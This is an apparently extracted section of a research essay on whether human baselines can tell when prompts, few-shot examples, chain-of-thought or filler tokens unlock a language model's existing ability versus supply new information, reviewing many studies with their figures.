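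Asking experts to estimate human performance is easier than measuring it, and *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in fields such as banking and law, gives a rough idea of how accurate such estimates are. Experts estimated that a sample of 96 tasks would take an average of 1.70 hours each. Other experts who did the tasks from scratch took 1.37 hours, so the estimates were about a quarter too high. The estimators had a median of 11 years' experience and were judging work in their own professions. Guessing how much a particular sentence would help a stranger is probably harder.

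*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists details a developer should disclose about a human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences from the model's test. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why. An evaluator using the human test would also have to report what the participants already knew.

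### Whether a human is the right yardstick

A more basic objection is that even a well-measured human may be the wrong thing to compare a model with. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a creature knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does in a particular test. Latent ability is competence that does not appear in performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people often ignore this distinction when they compare humans with machines.

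His examples come from the study of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers show them puppet shows instead, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall. Changing the test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case only his vocal tract was preventing him from using language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

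The human test works well on these cases if the human is an adult. An adult doesn't need a puppet show to demonstrate that she understands gravity, or sign language to demonstrate that she can speak, so both changes count as attempts at unlocking. The test works here because only the creature under study faces the obstacle, but it fails when the adult faces it too, as in the earlier case of multiplying without paper.

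In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for obstacles of this kind in 13 open models. An auxiliary task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. In one of their problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In one version of the test, the model had to write its own answer. In the less demanding version, it passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

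In a second comparison, the researchers tested two methods: asking a model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and checking which one it assigned the higher probability. The less demanding method generally gave better scores, and its advantage tended to shrink as models grew larger or trained for longer. This pattern was largely absent in one family of models, and for problems like the one about the coat, the link with size was not statistically significant. Part of the advantage on those problems may also come from item information, since guessing between two candidate answers is right half the time.

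The human test can't be applied to reading off probabilities, because nobody can read a sentence's probability directly from a person's brain. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) make this objection to Hu and Frank in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. They add that people find it extremely easy to judge whether a sentence is well formed, so it makes little sense to call the task demanding. But a task that is easy for people can still hinder a model, and in that case comparing the model with people is misleading.

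Their other argument is stronger. They say that if probabilities reveal knowledge of grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the best cut-off they found classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly. A defender of the method can answer that a rare but correct sentence may be less probable than a common mistake, which is why Hu and Frank compared sentences in closely matched pairs. Leivada and colleagues reply that people don't need such pairs. The dispute is about whether picking the better of two sentences is the same ability as judging one sentence alone, and a gain in human performance cannot settle that.

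*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of holding models to human standards without good reason. Auxiliary oversight means assuming that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence. Mechanistic chauvinism means assuming that a model has no real competence if it succeeds by a method unlike ours. The paper cites Andrew Lampinen's finding that models matched people on difficult grammar once the models, like the people, received some orientation to the task.

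One of their cases shows that the result can depend on how the ability is defined. Researchers gave models puzzles in which a string of letters changes and the solver has to change another string in the same way. Models scored lower when the alphabet was in scrambled order. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without a tool for running code. A counting tool would probably help people little, because they can look back at the printed alphabet, so the human test would classify the tool as unlocking ability. That is right if counting is only an obstacle to showing a grasp of analogy, but if counting is part of the ability under test, the tool has supplied some of that ability.

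The imagined human is also often too capable. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" to the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. In the human test, this habit can make the evaluator's classification more or less accurate. A longer time limit wouldn't help an imagined person who never tires or loses concentration, so the evaluator correctly classifies it as unlocking. Real participants would have benefited from the extra time, producing a false positive. But if the imagined person also knows every convention of the task, explaining one wouldn't help them, and the evaluator mistakes information for unlocking.

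The best defence of the human test is that it does not require people and models to think alike. A hint that correctly rules out two of four options makes the question easier for any solver who understands and believes it, however that solver chooses between the other two. The test uses people only to detect information. Millière and Rathkopf defend a similarly modest use of comparison with humans, as a starting point in the search for abilities and not as a condition that a model must satisfy.

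On this defence, people and models don't need to receive the hint in the same form. Firestone notes that researchers who study how rewards affect learning give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because identical rewards would make the comparison worse. A tester could similarly decode an answer key before giving it to people, or give them a readable counterpart of a prompt that only a model can use. This removes some of the false negatives that come from unreadable material, if somebody knows how to translate it.

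The defence still depends on people and models responding to information in roughly the same way. In one exception, Webson and colleagues found that people followed a clear but misleading instruction that most of the models disregarded. A tester can check for this by first giving both people and the model a hint that certainly contains information, such as one that rules out wrong options. If people do not improve with that hint, their failure to improve with another prompt is not evidence that the other prompt contains no information.

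## Few-shot examples: teaching a task or showing which task is meant

Few-shot prompting is hard to classify because solved examples can give a model several things at once. Suppose a bank sorts customers' messages into numbered categories, and a prompt pairs a few messages with their numbers, such as "My new card still hasn't arrived: 12". The examples show the answer format (a bare number), the range of inputs (short messages about cards and transfers) and the label convention (12 means a late card). They also give evidence about the rule, such as whether a card lost in the post counts as late or lost. If every answer is neat and correct, the examples also suggest that the bank wants careful answers.

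The table shows which of these would help a clerk who already sorts such messages at work, and which would help a newcomer.

| What the examples show | Experienced clerk | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Helps if the test's format is new to her | Helps |
| Range of inputs | Hardly helps, since she knows what customers write | Helps a little |
| Label convention | Helps only if she doesn't know the numbers | Helps |
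| The rule | Does not help | Helps, given enough examples |
| A signal to take care | Helps only if she was being careless | Same, and care cannot replace the rule |

The examples will probably count as unlocking if the human test uses a clerk who knows the bank's numbers and format, but they will count as information if it uses the newcomer. Neither result shows which part of the examples the model used. To find that out, a researcher has to change one part and keep the others the same.

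### A grammar test with and without examples

Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) re-examined a comparison in which people had received much more help than the models. The task was to choose the right verb form in a sentence with one clause nested inside another. For example, "The actors that the boy behind the daughters" should continue with "interrupts", not "interrupt", because the verb's subject is "boy". There are eight sentence types, which differ in which of the three nouns are plural, and the hardest is this one, where a singular noun sits between two plural ones.

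In the original experiments, by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, people began each session with 40 training trials and got feedback after every trial, including during the real test. The models saw only the start of each sentence and did worse than random guessing on the hardest type of sentence, which suggested that they could not process it as reliably as people do.

Lampinen put two or eight correct sentences before each question. The two-sentence prompts used shorter structures, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." The eight-sentence prompts added some very simple sentences, such as "The dogs eat meat," and one or two long ones from the easier types. None of these sentences shared a noun, verb or preposition with the test.

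The main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On the hardest type, it chose the wrong verb 91.8% of the time with no examples, 19.2% with two and 15.8% with eight. With eight examples, its error rate on the other seven types was 8% or lower. The paper describes the result as under 10% in every condition, but its detailed figures contradict this for the hardest type. Two examples were enough for Chinchilla to make fewer errors than people on all eight types. A model a tenth of its size also beat people on the hardest type.

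Two short sentences can hardly have taught the model English grammar, and its errors without them suggest that it already knew a good deal. Without them, the model chose the plural verb 94% of the time when the noun that determines the verb was plural, averaged over the four sentence types of this kind, and 57% of the time when that noun was singular. It leaned heavily towards plural verbs, but its choice did depend on the right noun. Eight examples cut that 57% error rate to about 9%.

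Lampinen also tested whether the examples had to be nested. He wrote sentences in which each verb follows its own subject before the next subject begins, as in "The computer is recording what the children build." With eight of these in the prompt, the model's error rate on the hardest type was still well below the human rate, and replacing them with nested sentences lowered it only a little further. He concludes that the prompt mainly shows the model that the context is grammatical sentences with several nouns and verbs. The model had learned to continue all sorts of internet text, including careless forum posts. In a sample of 43 nested sentences from its training data, at least 7 contained clear grammatical errors.

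Telling Chinchilla to complete the sentences "carefully and with correct grammar" barely changed its errors, while examples helped much more. Chinchilla is a base model, meaning its developers had not trained it to follow instructions. A newer model might need only the instruction.

The comparison with people is looser than the numbers make it look, because people read Italian and had until the end of the sentence to spot an error, while the models read English and had to choose the next word. These differences don't affect the fall from 91.8% to 19.2%, which compares the model with itself.

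Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. The first time people saw each type after training, they got the hardest type wrong 53.7% of the time and another type wrong 61.8% of the time, so they were no better than guessing. They seemed to improve as they saw more sentences of the hardest type, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Only 55 people completed the experiment, and each saw the hardest type five times, which is too little data to prove that people learned during the test. But the results don't support the idea that they could handle these sentences from the start.

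Nobody has run the human test on this task, because Lakretz and colleagues trained every participant. If practice does help people, the test would classify it as information. That would misdescribe the people, who presumably knew how verbs agree with nouns and needed practice at keeping three nouns in mind. The classification would be partly right for the model, because a base model has to infer from the prompt that it should give correct answers, which people in an experiment already know. The examples gave Chinchilla that small piece of information, and it then used grammar it already had. As with the sentence "A means favourable" in the film-review case, an evaluator who subtracted the whole gain as outside help would badly underrate the model.

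Examples of a similar kind can also teach. Hardt, in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025), gave GPT-4 sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy" and asked "Who saw who?" (The driver saw the student.) On sentences with four levels of nesting, GPT-4 answered 19.5% of the questions correctly without examples and 84.5% with five. The examples were solved questions at the same depth as the test, and the answer was always the two nouns just before the verb. A model or a person could learn that shortcut from the examples without understanding the sentence.

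Hardt therefore asked about a different verb, for which the shortcut fails. GPT-4 then scored 0% at four levels with no examples, 41% with five and 84% with twenty-five. This gradual improvement looks more like learning than Chinchilla's jump after two sentences does, though GPT-4 may have been learning a more complicated shortcut. Its score also fell to 69% with thirty examples.

### Changing the labels

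Researchers have tried to separate the effects of an example's parts by making some of them false. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave the examples random labels, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six language models, each used in two ways, on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones.

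Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So these models gained mainly from seeing what the inputs and possible answers looked like, and little from seeing which answer went with which input. A person who knew what film reviews were might well use the examples in the same way, and treat the wrong labels as mistakes.

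Random labels are a weak test of whether a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels, because with two labels about half the examples are still correct and the errors follow no pattern. Reversed (or "flipped") labels teach a consistent false rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed every label in the examples but scored the answers by the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%, so the model was clearly using the pairing. Small models mostly kept answering as before, and none of the original GPT-3 models fell clearly below chance.

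Training a model to follow instructions made it less likely to reverse its answers to match false labels. The accuracy of Google's instruction-trained PaLM models never fell clearly below guessing, while that of ordinary PaLM fell as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary labels restored the ability to reverse answers. A model that doesn't follow false labels may therefore still be able to learn from labels, but rely more on their usual meanings.

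*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) names the two ways of using examples. In task recognition, the model works out from the examples which familiar task it faces and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it learns a new pairing of inputs and labels from the examples. In the terms of the human test, recognition is close to unlocking ability, and learning is close to adding information.

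The experiment measured recognition by assigning meaningful labels to the examples at random. It measured learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers or letters and removing all instructions, so a model could infer what a label meant only from the inputs paired with it. Recognition worked even in very small models and hardly improved with model size or more examples, while learning improved with both. With 32 examples, the largest models did better with arbitrary labels than with randomly assigned meaningful ones.

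The word "learning" can mislead here, because a model that can already sort reviews perfectly needs only one bit of information from the examples to know which label goes with which group. Success with arbitrary labels shows that the model learned the label convention, but not that the examples taught it to judge reviews. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches patterns in the examples to concepts it already has.

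### What newer label experiments found

Those experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Later results vary by model and task, at least for small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight that had reversed labels. The reversed examples disrupted its answers but did not get it to follow the new rule, since its answers matched the reversed labels only about half the time. The paper's headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is true by definition, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

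By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn reversed labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. A model that has difficulty with reversed labels may also still be able to learn the reversed rule. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. It did very badly with examples in the prompt, but much better after further training on examples.

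Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, left the labels correct and disguised the inputs by replacing words. In one version, a replaced word always had the same substitute, so "school" might become "apple" throughout. In the control, each appearance of a word got a new random substitute. A model can work out the substitutions only in the consistent version, so the difference between the two scores measures learning from the examples. With 50 examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.6% on consistently disguised product reviews and 72.5% on the control. On the other three datasets, the difference was between 0.8 and 6.5 points.

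The human test would probably get this case wrong, as with the answer key in cipher. Most people would gain nothing from 50 consistently disguised examples in a timed test, so the human test would count the model's extra 10 points as latent ability. But the researchers designed the experiment so that those points came from information in the examples.

Some evidence also suggests that recognition and learning use different parts of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate sets of attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) for them. If this holds up in larger models, a researcher could switch off one set and see how much of the gain from the examples remains.

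### Rules and languages absent from training

Invented rules come closer to a pure case of teaching. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared models with people from an earlier experiment who had learned a made-up word such as "wudsy". A hidden rule, such as "blue or small, but not both", determined which coloured shapes the word applied to. People saw 25 sets of shapes and were given the right answers after each set. The models got the shapes as text, along with the right answers for all the earlier sets.

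The experiment covered 112 rules. On the last quarter of the shapes, people were right 83.5% of the time, Gemma-7B 84.0% and GPT-4 81.3%. The human test works well here because nobody can know beforehand what "wudsy" means. If examples help people find out, the examples contain information.

Even so, the models did not have to learn everything from the examples, because they already knew what "blue", "small" and "or" mean. Much of the task was to find the right combination, and they could score well without finding it. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule, its final version was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the simpler rules, but for none of the rules that compare a shape with others in its set, such as "the only blue object". GPT-4 still labelled about 69% of the last shapes correctly under those comparison rules, so it was probably relying on rough approximations.

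An invented language requires far more information. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten real languages by swapping their letters and giving them made-up names. French, for example, became "Gerestal". GPT-5.1 could not undo the disguise even with step-by-step instructions, and without other help its translations were unrelated to the original. The researchers then added word lists, three translated passages and notes on grammar.

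This material helped the model understand the disguised languages, but Bafna and colleagues still judged its translations unusable in both directions. Only 11.9% of its translations into English and 1% of those out of English received better than the worst possible score. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones may do better. A person with a dictionary and plenty of time would also improve, so the human test would again rightly classify the material as information.

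*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model with no previous knowledge of any human language. It was trained only on artificial sequences, each generated by a newly invented set of rules. When the researchers put natural-language text in its prompt, the model began to predict how the text would continue. When they gave it numerals, it learned to count, compare quantities and add approximately. These gains required both new information and existing ability, because everything the model knew about human language came from the prompt, while its ability to pick up a pattern from a prompt came from training.

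The form of the information can matter as much as the amount. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), invented a ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. People and models learned it from statements comparing neighbouring pairs, such as Einstein and Lincoln. Models with these statements in the prompt passed 90% accuracy on them after two rounds, while people needed about ten. But people were better at inferring the comparisons they had not seen.

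When the researchers replaced the statements with the finished ranking, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy became almost perfect. The statements about neighbours already determine the ranking, so by Shannon's measure the list added no information. It only saved the model the work of combining the statements. A finished list would probably help people too, since those who said they had kept a ranking in mind scored about 10 points higher than the rest. The list would therefore count as information under the human test. Part of the model's gain may also have come from the shorter prompt, because its accuracy rose substantially when the researchers removed only the irrelevant statements.

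### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Current models can read prompts that hold hundreds of examples, which makes it practical to teach them large labeling schemes. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses several tests of this kind, including one with 77 categories of banking question. Each category has an arbitrary number, and a model can learn what the numbers mean only from the examples. The paper contrasts this with most of its other tasks, in which the examples only show the format.

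Someone who can sort the messages perfectly but doesn't know which number stands for which category lacks about 376 bits of information, because there are 77! ways to match the numbers to the categories. An evaluator should expect very low scores without examples, even from a model that understands every message. Examples would greatly help a bank clerk who didn't know the numbers, so an evaluator using the human test would correctly conclude that the examples contain information. But the test would not show that the clerk, and perhaps the model, could already tell the categories apart.

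More examples do not always help. *AdapShot* (2026) varied the number from 0 to 1,024. On one question-answering test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% with 256 examples and 73% with 512. On another task, Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 78% with 256 examples, then slowly declined as more were added. These are small models, and larger ones may cope with longer prompts. But *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites earlier studies that also got their best results with fewer than the maximum number of examples.

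Extra correct examples cannot reduce the information in a prompt, so these declines must reflect how well the models use it. As with the 600-page manual, people who had to read 512 examples under a time limit might gain nothing from them. The human test would be fairer if people could search the examples for similar cases.

### When the human test classifies examples correctly

The human test works best when the tester has invented the rule or label convention, and people can read the examples and have time to use them. The "wudsy" rules meet these conditions. If people improve, the examples gave them information they lacked, and a model would have had to get it from the prompt too.

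The human comparison is unreliable when people already know what the examples convey. Someone who speaks English and knows that she is taking a grammar test learns nothing from "The dogs eat meat", but the same sentence helps show a base model what kind of text to produce. If practice improves her score anyway, researchers will conclude for the wrong reason that the examples give information, and if it doesn't, they will overlook the cue that the model received. In Webson and colleagues' pilot, the same feedback helped some undergraduates much more than others, which shows how much the result depends on the person.

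The human test also cannot separate the sources of a gain when the examples convey several things that people lack. Suppose a model scores 2% on the 77 banking categories without examples and 85% with them, and people improve by a similar amount. The human result confirms that the examples contain information, but the model may have learned to tell the categories apart or may have learned only their numbers. A tester can find out by replacing the examples with a list of what each number means. If the model then scores 80%, it could already sort the messages, and the examples mainly told it which number to write. If it scores 20%, the examples probably also taught it the boundaries between categories.

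## Chain-of-thought: time to think or instruction in how to think

There are three ways to get a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, all called chain-of-thought. A tester can add a fixed phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, or include solved examples that show their working. A developer can also train the model to reason at length without being asked. These interventions differ in how much they tell the model. The phrase gives no information about the answers, while a worked solution may show a method that the model lacked. Training can teach the model new methods or make it use ones it already has.

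### Why writing helps a model

A language model produces one token at a time and computes each token with a fixed number of layers, about 60 in the open model DeepSeek V3. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model cannot work it out when it has to answer at once. But when the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next token, and the model can use all its layers again for the next step. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", and then it only has to add the two results.

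Scratch paper does much the same for a person. Like decrypting a message, writing out the steps creates usable information through calculation alone.

This is why the human test misclassifies the fixed phrase. If people write more down and score higher when told to work step by step, the test classifies the phrase as information, as it does paper and extra time, even though the phrase contains no information about the problems.

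Evidence from base models suggests that a model needn't be told that the task rewards working things out, even if the phrase does convey this. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that short fixed openings produced substantial gains although they contained neither an instruction to reason nor a demonstration. It examined associations between particular tokens and reasoning in the training data as a possible cause, and found that changing these associations could remove an opening's effect. Such an opening works rather like the string that unlocks a password-locked model, except that nobody set it up on purpose. People haven't learned the association and would presumably gain nothing from the opening, so the human test would correctly classify it as unlocking. The test could then give the opposite verdict on the phrase, even though both simply start the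 model reasoning.

### Worked examples that include the reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting began with worked examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight solved problems and gave them to models in two versions, one with only questions and answers and one that also showed the working. In one problem, the working says that Roger starts with 5 tennis balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Google's largest PaLM model solved 18% when the examples gave only answers and 57% when they included the working.

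That gain must have come from the method in the examples, the room to work before answering, or both, because both versions showed the answer format and the range of questions. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these two causes with control prompts. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and it did about as well as when the examples gave only answers. In another, the examples gave their reasoning after the answer, and again the model gained almost nothing.

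The second control matters most for the human test. The prompt still contained the explanations, but the model had to answer before writing any of its own. A person who had just learned a method from the explanations might still do better by applying it in her head, but the models did not. Whatever they learned from the examples was therefore of little use unless they could write out their reasoning before answering.

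The exact content of the examples also mattered little. Solutions written by other people, solutions in a terser style and problems taken from GSM8K's own training set all gave large gains. Models with well under about 100 billion parameters didn't gain and wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which suggests that the examples couldn't give a model an ability it lacked.

Kojima and colleagues' results on MultiArith give a rough estimate of how much the method in the worked solutions contributed. Eight worked solutions raised accuracy by about 75 points, and the fixed phrase raised it by 61 without showing the model any method. The other 14 points may come from the method, or from the examples getting the model to write out its steps more reliably.

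Some worked examples clearly teach a method. In one that Wei and colleagues used, the problem is to find how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500. The solution groups the numbers by length, giving 9 + 90 × 2 + 401 × 3 = 1,392. An adult who hadn't thought of grouping them would find the same problem for 1 to 1,000 much easier after reading this, and the human test would rightly classify the example as information. So the test can work on reasoning examples, provided participants don't already know the method.

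### Where the gains are

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answering from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as keeping track of coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it.

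Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. On one of these, a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. They also found that worked reasoning examples did about as well as a plain request to reason, so the examples seem to have taught these models little.

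They then split problems into planning, such as turning a story into equations, and execution, the calculation that follows. Chain-of-thought helped mainly with execution. Models did better still when they wrote the plan and left the calculation to a separate program. *Post-Reasoning* (2026), drawing on a later benchmark, reports that reasoning also helps with geometry, graph problems and strategic games, but can make answers to simple factual questions worse.

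The gains from the phrase are mostly in calculation, which fits the comparison with scratch paper much better than the idea that the phrase works mainly by making models more careful or helping them recall facts. If it did, models should also gain on questions of common sense and reading comprehension. Paper probably helps people on many of the same tasks, since it is useful for long division but of little use for remembering a capital city. But this resemblance doesn't support the human test, which treats a human gain as a sign that the elicitation gives information.

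### Dots, counting and empty thoughts

If models benefit from extra computation, meaningless tokens might also help. Wei and colleagues tried dots, which had no effect, and other researchers of that period mostly found the same unless they had trained a model to use such tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes one version of that training, which adds special pause tokens to give the model time to think.

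Newer models can use filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning, with text such as the numbers from 1 to 300 placed between the problem and the answer. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Three hundred words of dummy Latin helped as much, and so did stating the problem five times.

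The counting prompt also included an explanation that the numbers gave the model extra space to process the problem, so it was not pure filler. But repeating the problem without any such explanation helped just as much. Counting does not help every model. On a set of arithmetic problems, counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem instead raised it to 68%.

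Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what happens inside two open models as they process the filler. On one task, solving short systems of equations with made-up variable names, DeepSeek V3 got 31% right without filler and 61% with it. Filler placed before the question gave no gain on any of their tasks, which makes sense if the model uses the filler to work on a question it has already read.

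The researchers could also read intermediate results from the model's internal state at the filler positions. When the model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for instance, tungsten's number appeared early in the filler, carbon's later, and the sum just before the answer. To test whether the model used these values, they copied the internal state at the filler positions from one system of equations into another with a different intermediate value. The model changed its answer in about 35% of cases. It gave the other problem's answer in only 6%, but that answer rose on average from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

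This is good evidence that a model can gain from computation alone, since dots give it no information. It also shows that the human test is ambiguous, because the tester has to decide whether the human equivalent of filler is the marks on the page or the time. Printing 300 numbers under a question would not help a person, so the test would classify the filler as unlocking. Giving her the time it takes to read them would help, because she could keep working on the question, so the test would classify the same filler as information.

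Filler accounts for only a small part of the gain from written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens, 45 points more than when it answered immediately. Filler raised the immediate-answer score by about 6 points. Most of the gain seems to require the model to work out intermediate results and write them down itself.

Text that merely sounds like reasoning doesn't serve this purpose. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted empty rambling into models' reasoning, with sentences such as "Let me break this down step by step." Scores fell even though the models could continue reasoning afterwards. The researchers' example ends by announcing that the answer follows, so the insertion may have cut the real reasoning short, which would explain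 why it did harm when dots can help.

### Models that reason without being asked

Telling a model to "think step by step" adds little accuracy if the model has built-in reasoning. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked eight models 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times under each prompt. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, the phrase improved the average accuracy of two models without built-in reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 13.5% and 11.7%. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. These models took 20% to 80% longer to answer when given the phrase.

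The small gains are expected if the phrase unlocks an ability that training has already unlocked. But the phrase may instead have once given models information that they have since learned. A note explaining British dates would also stop helping once a model had learned the convention.

Many models without a reasoning mode also write out their reasoning by default, and some do so even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show that this can badly distort a comparison. They told 29 open models to give only the final answer and never to show any working. The models still wrote long answers (more than 16 tokens) about a third of the time. Many of these contained real reasoning steps, though some only restated the question.

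Ariel and colleagues therefore measured the gain from chain-of-thought over two baselines. For the requested baseline, they asked the model for the answer alone. For the forced baseline, they began the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 more tokens. On the same 398 mathematics problems, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one. In about one in five pairs of models, switching baselines changed which model gained more. Of 20 published comparisons they checked, 16 had no safeguard against the model reasoning in the baseline.

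Both figures for Qwen4-Max are useful. The smaller one measures what a user who asks for just the answer would gain by asking for reasoning, and the larger one comes closer to measuring what writing out the reasoning contributes. The forced baseline carries a risk, because starting a model's reply for it can disturb the model, as seems to have happened with one model in the study. Testers face a similar choice in the human test, because a person asked only for the product of 17 and 24 will still work it out in her head unless she has too little time.

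The study also found that the effect of few-shot examples depended on the baseline. Adding five solved questions with answers but no working lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points under the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points under the forced one. The examples showed the models that short answers were wanted, and the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%. An evaluator who saw only the 5.7-point drop might conclude that the examples were useless, when they helped slightly but also stopped most of the reasoning.

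It is harder to say whether training a model to reason gives it new ability. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets rewards for success, mainly taught models when to use mechanisms they already had. Training on a stronger model's written solutions changed the mechanisms themselves. Reinforcement learning is therefore closer to unlocking ability, and training on solutions is closer to teaching. The nearest human equivalents are graded practice and lessons from a teacher. Both would probably help people, so we could not tell the two kinds of training apart by testing people.

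### Tasks on which thinking harms people

More reasoning sometimes lowers a model's score. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.6-27B could identify palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. With no examples in the prompt, turning on the model's reasoning mode raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, reasoning lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6%, because the model missed more of the palindromes.

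*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories in which the solver has to track what characters believe about each other's beliefs. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. This drop may overstate the harm from longer reasoning, because some failures may have occurred when the output limit cut the reasoning short. The researchers limited most models to 2,048 tokens of output, and another model's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where such a limit would cut off English text.

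Thinking in words can also make people do worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked whether this predicts where chain-of-thought harms models. They took six kinds of psychology task on which people had done worse when they deliberated or explained, wrote many more items for each, and tested models with and without chain-of-thought. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. For the task on rules with exceptions, a higher number is worse.

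| Task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Artificial grammar** | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| **Recognising faces** | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| **Rules with exceptions** | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| **Logical inconsistency (one of three sets)** | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| **Tilting cups** | 38% | 40% |
| **Choosing an apartment (closest choices)** | 47% | 45% |

In the artificial grammar task, the solver sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and judges whether a new string follows them too. People can often do this without being able to say how, and in some studies they did worse when told to look for rules they could put into words. Most of the models also did worse when they reasoned, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. Because these are two different models,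 reasoning may not account for the whole 36-point gap.

The face task shows one face and then five candidates, all of which fit the same description of hair, eyes, age and so on. Describing a face makes people worse at recognising it, presumably because words leave out the details that distinguish one face from another. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested got worse too, although one model's drop was not statistically significant.

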